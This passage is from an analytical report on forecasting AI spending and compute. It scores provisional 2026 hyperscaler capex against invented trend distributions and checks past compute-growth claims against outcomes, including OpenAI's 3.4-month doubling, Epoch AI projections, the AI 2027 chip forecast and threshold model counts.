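Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026*, one example of those lower expectations, put spending by the same five companies at $690 billion, including $50 billion for Oracle. The January guidance comes to the same total when Oracle's $50 billion is added to the other four companies' $640 billion. This total is not exactly comparable to Epoch AI's quantity, because Oracle's figure is for a fiscal year that ended in May.

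None of these numbers came with a probability distribution, so the three distributions below were invented for this comparison, and their scores don't measure how well Epoch AI or Futurum Group forecasts. Epoch AI also describes its later extensions of the cash-capex and cash-flow trends as "not all-things-considered forecasts".

| Forecast | Median for 2026 | Growth on 2025 | Spread | 90% interval |
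|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | $770bn | 1.7x | 0.25 | $510bn to $1,160bn |
| Slower growth | $634bn | 1.4x | 0.25 | $420bn to $960bn |
| Guidance | $690bn | 1.5x | 0.15 | $540bn to $880bn |

The spread of 0.25 is close to the forecast-error formula's one-year-ahead result of 0.23, which assumes a volatility of 0.2 estimated from three yearly changes. The guidance forecast has a narrower spread of 0.15 because companies know their own budgets. That may be too narrow, since guidance for 2025 missed by 0.21 log units for the three companies in the earlier comparison.

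### Where 2026 stands

The five companies had not filed full-year figures by early November 2026, so any score is provisional. The table shows what each company expects to spend, except Oracle, whose calendar-year figure has to be estimated.

| Company | Expected capex for 2026 | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $195–205bn | Cash purchases |
| Amazon | $220bn | Cash purchases |
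| Meta | $135–145bn | Cash purchases and principal payments on finance leases |
| Microsoft | $170bn | Purchases, including unpaid ones, and new finance leases |
| Oracle | About $75bn | Rough estimate |
| Total | $795–815bn | Mixed |

The Oracle estimate covers December 2025 to November 2026 because Epoch AI assigns Oracle's fiscal quarters to the calendar quarters they overlap most. Sawalka reports capex of $28.5 billion for June to August and guidance of $90–95 billion for the fiscal year ending in May 2027. Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Soars 7% After-Hours* splits that guidance into $70 billion of capital spending and $20–25 billion of prepayments for components. The twelve-month total is about $78 billion with prepayments and $70 billion without them, if the rest of each fiscal year's expected spending is spread evenly over its remaining quarters (arithmetic).

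Scoring the trend fairly requires measuring the outcome as Epoch AI does, by adding new finance leases to cash purchases. For Amazon, this means adding leases. Platformonomics, which includes them, puts Amazon's third-quarter spending at $78.7 billion, while Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying the Financial Times, gives $75.8 billion. Meta's figure would include new leases instead of the principal payments that Meta (2026) includes in its guidance, and Microsoft's would exclude unpaid purchases. These corrections probably come to a few tens of billions of dollars at most.

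The measures for 2025 are reasonably consistent. Platformonomics counted $416 billion for the four companies other than Oracle, which leaves $37 billion of the implied $453 billion for Oracle. That is about halfway between the $21 billion Oracle spent in fiscal 2025 and the $50 billion it projected for fiscal 2026, as expected for a calendar year that overlaps both.

The fourth quarter could still move the total in either direction. Platformonomics calculates that Alphabet must spend $63–73 billion in the quarter to meet its guidance, up from $51.4 billion in the third. Meta must spend $49–59 billion, up from $34.9 billion (calculated here). Both could fall short, as Microsoft did when it cut $5 billion from its figure in October because other companies delivered capacity late.

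Amazon seems more likely to overshoot its plan to spend $220 billion this calendar year. Its net purchases of property and equipment were $210.7 billion in the twelve months to September, based on the cash flows in Amazon (2026), so it needs to spend only about $9 billion more in the fourth quarter than it did a year before. In the third quarter, its capex rose by more than $40 billion from a year earlier (own calculation). Amazon has also raised its plan once already, from $200 billion in February to $220 billion in July, compared with $128 billion spent in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

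Capex of about $800 billion, or growth of about 1.8x, is a reasonable provisional outcome. The scores below are calculated using natural logarithms, and the Brier score is for the event that capex exceeds $750 billion.

| Forecast | Log score (higher is better) | CRPS (lower is better) | Interval score (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 0.46 | 0.061 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
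| Slower growth | 0.03 | 0.139 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Guidance | 0.49 | 0.089 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The outcome is ln(800/770) = 0.038 log units above the trend forecast's median, so the forecast's log score is −ln(0.25 × 2.507) − 0.038²/(2 × 0.25²) = 0.467 − 0.012 = 0.46.

The trend had the closest median and the best CRPS and Brier score. Guidance did best on the log score and the interval score because its distribution was narrower and the outcome still fell well inside it. The trend and slower growth tie on the interval score because their intervals are equally wide and both contain $800 billion. With a threshold of $900 billion, which the total will probably not reach, the trend would come last on the Brier score instead of first. Forecasters who choose the rule or the threshold after seeing results can usually find one that favors their forecast.

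The ranking by log score could also easily change. The trend forecast scores better than the guidance forecast if the total is above about $805 billion, which is within the range the companies expect. Counting Microsoft's leases the way Microsoft did in April would add about $15 billion, enough to put the trend forecast ahead.

The Student t distribution calculated earlier from three yearly changes is much wider than the trend forecast, with a 90% interval from about $390 billion to $1.5 trillion. Its log score here would be only slightly worse, at 0.41, because much of the extra width is in the tails and the distribution is nearly as dense around the centre. Its interval score would be clearly worse, at 1.35.

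### How little one year decides

The difference between two forecasts' log scores measures how strongly the outcome favours one over the other. Exponentiating it gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the outcome was under the first forecast than under the second. An outcome of $800 billion favours the trend over slower growth by about 1.5 to 1, and guidance over the trend by 1.04 to 1.

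Even a perfect hit would settle very little. Suppose capex grows exactly 1.7x, and compare the trend with the slower forecast at the same spread of 0.25. Their centres differ by ln(1.7/1.4) = 0.194, so

likelihood ratio = exp(0.194² / (2 × 0.25²)) = exp(0.302) = 1.35.

Someone who thought the two forecasts equally likely beforehand should now give the 1.7x forecast a probability of 57%. If both forecasters had used a spread of 0.1, the same outcome would have favoured 1.7x by 6.6 to 1, but only because both would have claimed to know much more about next year.

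If 1.7x is the right centre, each independent year adds 0.302 to the logarithm of the ratio on average, so reaching 20 to 1 would take ln 20 / 0.302, or about ten years. A longer horizon doesn't help either. Over three years the gap between the forecasts grows to 0.58, but the spread also grows, to 0.25√3 = 0.43 if the yearly shocks are independent. An outcome exactly at the 1.7x forecast after three years then favours 1.7x by 2.5 to 1, the same as three such outcomes in successive years.

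The 2026 result still counts against anyone who was certain of a slowdown. If capex ends the year near $800 billion, a forecaster who put the median at 1.4x with a spread of 0.08 will have missed by nearly three standard deviations.

### Calibration and sharpness

A single outcome reveals little about a forecaster's skill, so people judge forecasters by their records. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 90% of outcomes fall inside the 90% intervals. Someone could achieve this coverage without skill by making nine of every ten intervals too wide to miss and the tenth certain to miss. Forecasts should therefore also be judged on sharpness, which is the narrowness of the forecast distributions and depends only on the forecasts. A good forecaster is as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. The log score and the CRPS reward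 both calibration and sharpness.

Checking intervals uses only part of a distribution. The probability integral transform (PIT) uses all of it. It is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome:

PIT = F(y).

If the forecasts are calibrated, PIT values over many outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Values clustered near both ends mean the distributions were too narrow, values clustered in the middle mean they were too wide, and mostly high values mean the forecasts were too low. An outcome of $800 billion gives a PIT of 0.56 for the trend, 0.82 for slower growth and 0.84 for guidance, all ordinary values for a calibrated forecaster.

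A perfect short record is weak evidence of good calibration too. If a forecaster's 90% intervals have 90% coverage, the chance that five independent intervals all contain the outcome is 0.9⁵ = 59%. If the forecaster is overconfident and the intervals have only 70% coverage, the chance is 0.7⁵ = 17%. Five hits out of five therefore favour 90% coverage over 70% coverage by a likelihood ratio of 3.5 to 1.

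The number of outcomes needed to test calibration depends on the acceptable error rates. Suppose a test should wrongly reject a forecaster with 90% coverage at most 5% of the time and catch one with 70% coverage at least 80% of the time. By the binomial distribution, the test needs 25 independent outcomes and rejects anyone with six or more misses. The calibrated forecaster then fails 3% of the time, and the overconfident one fails 81% of the time. Reducing both error rates to about 5% takes about 40 outcomes. Under the original 5% and 80% requirements, distinguishing 90% coverage from 80% takes about 70 outcomes, by a normal approximation.

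Recording how far each outcome fell from the forecast's centre, as well as whether the interval contained it, can reduce the number of outcomes needed to detect miscalibration. If the forecasts are normal distributions and their 90% intervals contain only 70% of outcomes, their stated spread is too small by a factor of 1.59. A test on the squared distances, each divided by the stated variance, can detect that with 14 outcomes at the looser standard (arithmetic). The reduction depends on the forecasts having the right centre and shape, and 14 outcomes can't establish either. At one forecast a year, collecting 14 outcomes would take until about 2040.

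### Why ten forecasts may count as one

Chip sales, capex and training compute all depend on the same budgets and largely on Nvidia's chips, so a single cut or delay would make every forecast for that year too high. Forecasting many such quantities in one year therefore gives much less evidence about calibration than forecasting over many years.

If every pair of forecast errors has correlation ρ, the effective number of observations among k forecasts is

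k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If we assume ρ = 0.7, three forecasts count as 1.25 independent ones, ten count as 1.4, and the total can never exceed 1/0.7 = 1.43. Strictly, the formula applies to the average error. Hits and misses are less correlated than errors, so the effective number is somewhat higher for checking coverage.

In the extreme case where five outcomes always hit or miss together, the calibrated forecaster has a 90% chance of five hits out of five and the overconfident one has a 70% chance. The likelihood ratio falls from 3.5 to about 1.3, the same as for a single forecast.

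Splitting capex by company has the same problem. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's capex was 2.2 times its level a year earlier, Alphabet's was 2.1 times and Meta's was 1.8 times, according to Platformonomics. Anyone who had forecast a slowdown at each company would have been wrong three times for largely the same reason.

Dependence between forecasts can be less obvious when they have different subjects. Epoch AI also extended the five companies' trends in cash capex and cash from operations, and found that the two would cross around the third quarter of 2026, taking combined free cash flow to zero. According to Finance.ua, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had a combined free cash flow of −$45.2 billion that quarter, and Microsoft had $18.6 billion. Adding Oracle's −$5.4 billion for June to August gives a total of about −$32 billion. The crossing came roughly when the trends implied, but it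 depended heavily on capex continuing to rise, so it isn't a second independent success for the capex trend.

A single shock can also affect the errors in forecasts for successive years. If someone predicts capex for both 2027 and 2028 at the end of 2026, a shock in 2027 affects both errors. With a known growth rate and independent yearly shocks of equal size, the two errors have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71. Adding forecasters doesn't make calibration easier to judge either. If a hundred people predict 2026 capex, their scores can show who did better that year, but all the scores depend on the same outcome.

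If a year's forecasts count as 1.25 to 1.4 independent ones, collecting the equivalent of 25 independent forecasts would take 18 to 20 years. Quarterly forecasts would provide outcomes faster, but they mainly test calibration a few months ahead, when forecasters can take much of the answer from companies' guidance. A forecaster's record on unrelated questions supplies more independent outcomes, but it is evidence about that person's judgement, and a well-calibrated person can still use a bad model of AI spending.

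## How past claims about compute growth turned out

People have published growth rates for AI compute since 2018, and a few of these claims are now old enough to compare with what happened. Each error in this section is the base-ten logarithm of the ratio of the outcome to the value the claim implied. An error of +1 means that developers used ten times as much compute as the claim implied, and −1 means a tenth as much. If a claim only described past growth, the error applies to the extrapolation rather than to the claim itself. All extrapolations and errors are calculated from published figures.

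### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5x a year. The original wording, which AI Impacts quotes, was 3.5 months. The correction raises the implied growth over five years by about 40%.

OpenAI's data ran from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, to AlphaGo Zero in 2017, which used 300,000 times as much compute. When a paper gave enough detail about its model, OpenAI counted the operations. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually 33%. The two methods agree closely for AlexNet. The figure for Google's neural translation system is less certain because it includes a multiplier of about 32 to allow for the production model's much larger data set. OpenAI aimed to estimate each point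 to within a factor of two or three, but it gave no uncertainty interval for the growth rate.

In the post, OpenAI expected cost and the physics of chips to end the trend eventually, but noted that the largest runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. OpenAI concluded that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term", but added that past trends could not show how long it would last, so even a stop a month later would not have contradicted the post.

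*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) quotes Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives, "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years". Brockman added that this required only proven hardware and no breakthroughs. His forecast has a rate and an end date but no probability.

By mid-2023, five years after mid-2018, the largest known training run was GPT-4's, at an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The compute the trend implied for that date depends on its starting point. AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) Twenty doublings from AlphaGo Zero's publication in October 2017 lead to 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP in June 2023, an error of −3.9 orders of magnitude.

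AlphaGo Zero, however, was far above the trend line. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a paper for a policy research centre at Georgetown University, put the line at 20,000 petaflop/s-days when GPT-3 was released in 2020. Extending the line from there gives 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by June 2023, an error of −2.2. Brockman's forecast was therefore too high by a factor of 160 or 8,400, depending on the starting level, which he didn't specify.

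The forecast-error formula for a random walk with drift gives an idea of how wide his range should have been. With five yearly changes and a five-year horizon, a 90% interval includes the smaller miss if the estimated volatility is about 0.75. That is plausible for such a fast series, since the cost of DNA sequencing had a volatility of 0.83 in Farmer and Lafond's sample. But the interval would have run from 1/160 of the forecast to 160 times the forecast, so five years of data could hardly support a useful five-year forecast.

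The shortfall was already visible in 2020, when GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, an error of −0.7 from the trend line. The forum post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* described a severe slowdown, in which the compute used for the largest run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Lohn and Musser, by contrast, wrote in January 2022 that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3.

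The two accounts differ mainly in where they start. From AlexNet to GPT-3, compute doubled about every 4.7 months, which looks like a modest slowdown. Growth seems to have stalled if the starting point is AlphaGo Zero, because compute barely doubled in the two and a half years between it and GPT-3. Epoch AI left the two AlphaGo systems out of its preferred fit partly because of this distortion.

Epoch AI still found a slowdown around 2018 without them. Its tentative explanation is that early researchers trained on far less hardware than they could have used, so they could scale up quickly with small clusters. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. If that is right, the 3.4-month doubling reflected how fast researchers caught up with the available hardware, and it could not have lasted no matter how much money they had.

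### Two predictions that cost would end the trend

Carey published his objection eight weeks after OpenAI's post. Compute was growing tenfold in a little under a year, while its price fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so he calculated that the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (An error in his formula makes these times slightly too long, and the correct range is 1.05 to 1.3 years.) He estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including preliminary runs, and assumed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment. At his growth rates, costs would reach that limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years.

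A government willing to spend 1% of US GDP, or $200 billion, could sustain the trend for five to six years, and for three or four more if specialised chips made compute another thousand times cheaper. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years, depending on who paid and how prices changed. He called Brockman's forecast bold because, in Carey's model, private companies would drop out before the end of the five years it covered.

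Carey was right that the trend would end, and Brockman was wrong. But Carey gave only an upper limit on how long the trend could last, so he could have been proved wrong only if it had lasted longer, and growth fell behind the trend long before costs came near the limit. Lohn and Musser think GPT-3 probably cost about $4.6 million to train, less than Carey's estimate for AlphaGo Zero. Developers fell behind while a large company could still easily afford to keep up. This supports Carey's conclusion much more than his explanation. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found that the cost of final training runs rose by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year between 2009 and 2022, while Carey's calculation implied 0.7 to 0.9 for the largest experiments. The two samples differ, and Epoch AI warns that true costs could be several times larger or smaller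 than its estimates.

Lohn and Musser made a similar argument three and a half years later, but gave the trend less time to continue. At Google's cloud prices, a model on the trend line at the end of 2021 would have needed more than a million petaflop/s-days and cost over $450 million. The projected cost of a training run would have passed that of the National Ignition Facility, an American fusion laboratory, in October 2022, and that of the search for the Higgs boson in May 2023. By June 2026, a single run would have cost more than the GDP of the United States. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would pass GDP only eleven months later.

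Lohn and Musser concluded from this that the trend should break "within two to three years at the latest", if it had not done so already. This forecast was correct, but it was fairly easy to make in January 2022, because the largest known models were already well below the trend line and continuing the trend would have led to absurd results within five years.

Lohn and Musser also expected future progress to depend more on algorithms and applications than on ever more compute. They wrote that they expected compute growth to continue, but readers could easily have concluded that it was nearly over. Growth of 11.5x a year was unsustainable, but the compute of the largest known run still grew 4.3x a year between GPT-3 in May 2020 and Grok 4 in July 2025, from 3 × 10²³ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

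### From Cotra's spending path to a projection for 2025

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated when AI might become transformative by comparing the compute that training such a system might require with the amount that would be available in each future year. To estimate the available amount, she forecast the price of compute, spending on it, and progress in algorithms.

Her total is hard to compare with any published training run because it measures effective compute, which counts a better algorithm as additional compute. Her spending path can only be checked in dollars, against the cost of the largest run. Checking the total instead could hide a large mistake, because a developer who spends half as much as forecast on chips twice as cost-effective as forecast still gets the forecast amount of compute.

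In 2022 Epoch AI replaced Cotra's compute forecast with an extrapolation from more than a hundred milestone models released since 1952. Training compute had doubled about every six months since the rise of deep learning, or 4x a year, compared with about every 20 months before that. Epoch AI repeated Carey's cost calculation with its own growth estimate and found that the faster growth could last another 8, 12 or 18 years, depending on how quickly hardware improved. It gave these scenarios weights of 75%, 20% and 5%, and assumed that growth would gradually slow back towards Moore's law, the historical doubling of chip performance every two years or so.

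Across ten thousand simulated paths, the largest training run in 2025 used a median of 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range of 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI stressed that these were "projections, not predictions", so the comparison below tests an extrapolation, not Epoch AI's judgement.

The result depends on which date in 2025 is used for scoring. On 1 January, the largest known training run was still Gemini Ultra's, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This was inside the projected range and slightly below the median, giving an error of −0.2. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which was trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This was 3.6 times the top of the range, and the error became +0.8.

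The projection seems to have missed mainly because it started from too low a level, not because of its growth rate. Extending GPT-3's compute at 4x a year gives 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, an error of only +0.14. The projection's range was also too narrow for a prediction interval, because the simulations varied only the growth rates and the date when growth would slow.

The same simulations gave a median of 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for 2030, with a range of almost three orders of magnitude. Starting from Grok 4, developers would need to increase the compute used in the largest training run by only 2.8x a year to reach the median by the start of 2030, or 2.3x a year to reach it by the end. If the trend of 5x a year continued, they would pass it in 2028.

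### The 4–5x trend and the missing data

By 2024 Epoch AI had three times as many estimates and summarised recent growth as 4–5x a year. It recommended this rate as a baseline for expectations, before considering bottlenecks or reasons for faster growth, but left the forecast itself to the reader.

Epoch AI tested its growth rate of 4x to 5x a year by starting from GPT-3 and predicting the training compute of two later models. At 4x a year, the largest model would have used 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and 4 × 10²⁵ when Gemini Ultra came out that December. At 5x, the figures are 3 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's own estimates for the two models are 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, so every prediction is within about 0.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of two. Both models were among the data used to choose the rate, so this was not a real backtest.

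Epoch AI also reported that data from before GPT-3's release would have given growth rates of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x a year for frontier models, which are those among the ten largest when released. The table extrapolates both rates from GPT-3.

| Rate fitted to data before GPT-3 | Implied for GPT-4 | Error | Implied for Gemini Ultra | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2x (notable models) | 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | +0.4 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | +0.4 |
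| 6.9x (frontier models) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | −0.5 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | −0.7 |

The slower rate did slightly better, although the faster one came from the models most similar to those being predicted. A forecaster in 2020 would have had no obvious reason to prefer the slower rate. The choice of which sample to fit was a matter of judgement, and it changed the implied value for Gemini Ultra by a factor of 15.

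Grok 4 is a cleaner test because it came out fourteen months after Epoch AI published the trend. Growth of 4x a year from Gemini Ultra implies 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, and 5x implies 6.5 × 10²⁶. Grok 4's estimated compute, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, falls between them. The errors are +0.04 and −0.11 orders of magnitude, which is small given that individual models often differ from the trend by a factor of two. Some of this accuracy is probably luck, since Grok 4 is only one model and its compute is itself an estimate.

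Epoch AI's newer estimate of the growth rate is 5x a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. If compute grew 4–5x a year from Grok 4, the largest run in November 2026 would use between 3 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest published estimate is still Grok 4's. If no larger run has taken place, the error is about −0.8 or −0.9 orders of magnitude, and the largest run has not grown for sixteen months.

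Grok 4's figure may well understate the 2026 frontier, because the hardware for much larger undisclosed runs exists. Lee calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025) that the largest site could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size in a month. Twenty runs at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each total 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the whole site could have matched Grok 4's total in about five weeks. Lee expected one data centre, Colossus 2, to more than double that capacity by the end of 2026. But companies may have used their sites to run many smaller experiments or serve customers, rather than devoting a whole site to one model. Until someone publishes an estimate for a larger run, the 4–5x trend can be neither confirmed nor refuted for 2026.

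Forecasting tournaments avoid some of these ambiguities by fixing a threshold and a date in advance. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before 1 June 2027. It opened in September 2025, when Grok 4 had already been trained with half that much compute, and it is still open. If training compute had grown 4–5x a year from Grok 4, a developer would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP around the start of 2026. At only 1.44x a year, a developer would pass it just before the deadline.

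Such a run is therefore likely if the growth trend continues, but it would be hard to confirm from the available evidence. A forecaster has to estimate both whether someone will do the run and whether outsiders will find out.

### The AI 2027 forecast of chip supply

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress. It predicts that the world's stock of AI compute will grow 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Dean describes this part of the supplement as an informed forecast that is relatively independent of the scenario's story.

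Dean calculates the rate by multiplying two others. He expects chip efficiency to grow 1.35x a year, following a trend estimated by Epoch AI, and the total chip area produced to grow 1.65x a year. The production estimate is based on two bottlenecks, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Dean expects raw capacity for both to double each year, but increasingly difficult manufacturing to reduce the gain by a factor of 1.2. He expects the supply of silicon wafers to become the main constraint only after 2027, slowing production growth to about 1.25x a year.

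A forecast built from a supply chain has an advantage over a trend line because an analyst can later check which component was wrong. Dean's yearly values, given without ranges, rise from 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 18 million in 2025, 40 million in 2026 and 100 million in 2027, so annual growth speeds up from 2.1x to 2.5x.

The forecast for the end of 2025 was very close. Dean counts the chips that exist, so the best comparison is Epoch AI's estimate of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold, which gives an error of +0.05, a slight underestimate. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a lower total of more than 15 million, based on an earlier edition of Epoch AI's data that included only part of the last quarter. If only installed chips were counted, 12 to 16 million, the forecast would be an overestimate.

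But the forecast's starting level was too high and its growth rate too low, and after one year the two errors happened to offset each other. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 6.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, compared with Dean's 8.5 million. Part of that difference may come from chips sold before 2022, which Epoch's estimates leave out. During 2025 the total grew almost threefold, while Dean had expected 2.1x. Scoring only the level at the end of 2025 would therefore give the forecast a nearly perfect score and miss the error in its growth rate.

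If growth stays above 2.25x, the offset will not last. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6x in a year. From 20 million at the end of 2025, that rate gives 52 million at the end of 2026 and 135 million at the end of 2027, against forecasts of 40 million and 100 million. The errors would be +0.11 and +0.13. To reach exactly 100 million, the total would have to grow 2.24x in each year, almost the rate in Dean's headline. The forecast for 2027 could still be right if production slows that year.

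Dean's predictions about individual companies depend more on the scenario. Dean predicted that the leading AI company would use 9% of the world's compute between July 2025 and February 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, so concentration seems to have increased a little faster than Dean expected.

The predicted training runs look too large so far. Dean predicted that the leading company would finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP by May 2025 and another of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by February 2026. If we compare both predictions with Grok 4, which came out two months after the first date, the errors are −0.3 and −0.9 orders of magnitude. The second error is less reliable because someone may have secretly done a bigger run by early 2026.

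### How many models will pass a threshold

The European Union's AI Act uses a training compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks, and the Biden administration proposed a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for export rules in its AI Diffusion Framework. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed these thresholds by the end of each year through 2028. Unlike most of the claims above, its forecasts include percentiles.

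| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32 to 64) | 77 (51 to 119) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3 to 11) | 24 (12 to 38) | 81 (45 to 148) |

The table shows medians, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets. To calculate them, Kumar and Manning projected the total compute used for AI, assumed that 30–40% of it would go into training released models, and divided that compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. They also had to assume what share of the total the largest run would use. If that share is smaller, more developers can train models near the frontier.

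Kumar and Manning's growth rate for total compute was 4.1x a year. It is a weighted average of the 6.3x they found in historical data and the 3.4x Dean forecast for the leading company's compute, with three times as much weight on Dean's figure. They call the weighting subjective and show results for other weightings.

When they published in April 2025, about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP and two had passed 10²⁶. Six of the 30 had appeared in the previous two months. At that pace, the count would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, well inside the interval. This rough extrapolation can't replace an actual count.

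Whoever scores the forecast has to use the same inclusion rules as the forecast itself. Kumar and Manning fitted their model to Epoch AI's database of notable models, and even for these the compute is often unknown. For 2023, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) had estimates for 44 of 70 base models. Missing estimates can only lower the count of models above a threshold, so if developers become more secretive, an accurate forecast could look too high.

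Kumar and Manning also applied their method to 2020–2023 and found that all 24 observed counts fell inside the 90% intervals. They take this as considerable evidence that the intervals for later years will hold, but the evidence is weaker than that. In four of the 24 cases, the observed count and the whole interval were zero. The counts for different thresholds overlap, since any model above 10²⁵ FLOP is also above 10²⁴, and all 24 come from only four years. Kumar and Manning also used data from those years to set up the model.

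A month later, Epoch AI published its own forecast of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24. Epoch AI started from investment in the largest training run and assumed that training compute would keep growing 4.6x a year. It counted each training run once, so two models built on the same base counted as one. Its "conservative" and "aggressive" scenarios gave about 10 and 80 models, but Epoch AI describes these as plausible extremes and attaches no probability to the range between them.

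Kumar and Manning borrowed Dean's growth rate but disagree with him about models above 10²⁷ FLOP. Their 95th percentile for the number of such models by the end of 2025 is zero, while Dean predicts that a training run of that size will finish by May. The published estimates support Kumar and Manning's forecast. They expect two such models by the end of 2026, with an interval from zero to five, and their interval for the end of 2027 excludes zero.

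### What a handful of claims can show

The table compares the extrapolations whose target dates have passed. The outcomes for training compute are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Claim | Data behind it | Yearly growth and stated range | Horizon | Error (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman's forecast for mid-2023 | 2012–2017 | 11.5x, no range | 5 years | −2.2 or −3.9 |
| 2022 projection of the largest run in 2025 | 1952–2022 | 4x at first; range of 0.8 OOM for 2025 | 3 years | −0.2 or +0.8 |
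| 2024 trend, extended to July 2025 | 2010–May 2024 | 4–5x | 14 months | +0.04 or −0.11 |
| *AI 2027* chip stock at the end of 2025 | Supply-chain data to early 2025 | 2.25x, no range | 9 months | +0.05 |

The more recent claims have smaller errors, but they also cover shorter horizons, falling from five years to nine months, and slower growth rates. Forecasters of equal skill would have produced a similar pattern, so the smaller errors don't show that forecasters learned from OpenAI's trend. The 2024 trend can't be tested over five years until 2029.

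The claims also depend on one another. Epoch AI's 2022 projection reused Carey's cost argument, Dean extended one of Epoch AI's hardware trends, and Kumar and Manning combined Epoch AI's data with Dean's growth rate. Epoch AI also estimated most of the outcomes. GPT-4 determines the error in one row of the table, and Grok 4 determines both the large error in another row and the small error below it. If the estimate for Grok 4 were too high by a factor of two, those two errors would change by 0.3 each. The four rows therefore amount to fewer than four independent tests, and the two forecasts of model counts will together add little more than one.

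These claims also aren't a fair sample of what people predicted. OpenAI's trend became famous because it was steep, and steep trends have more room to slow down. Its critics are easier to remember because the trend did break. Someone who predicted growth of 4x a year in 2018 would have done better than any of them, but a correct forecast with no dramatic conclusion attracts few citations. The average error in the table therefore can't be used to estimate how far off the next published growth rate will be. That would require collecting every claim when it appeared, including the unremarkable ones, and scoring them all under rules chosen in advance.

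## When a constant growth factor stops holding

OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time fit its data well until growth slowed, and any growth factor estimated from a few years of data can fail in the same way. Such a slowdown is usually hard to predict from the data, because a series that will soon level off can look almost exactly like one that will keep growing.

### An exponential and an S-curve through the same points

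The standard S-curve is the logistic,

y(t) = L / (1 + (L/y₀ − 1)e^(−rt)),

where y₀ is the starting value, L is the ceiling and r sets the speed. Its drift at any moment is r(1 − y/L). Far below the ceiling this is close to r, so the curve is nearly exponential. At half the ceiling, the inflection point, the drift has halved and the yearly additions start to shrink.

The table compares growth of 1.7x a year with two S-curves that start at the same value. One has a ceiling of 40 times that value (r = ln 1.8), and the other has a ceiling of 200 times (r = ln 1.72). All values are calculated from these parameters.

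| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 40 | S-curve, ceiling 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 8.4 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 14.2 | 13.1 | 14.1 |
| 6 | 24.1 | 18.6 | 23.0 |
| 7 | 41.0 | 24.4 | 36.6 |
| 8 | 69.8 | 29.5 | 55.6 |

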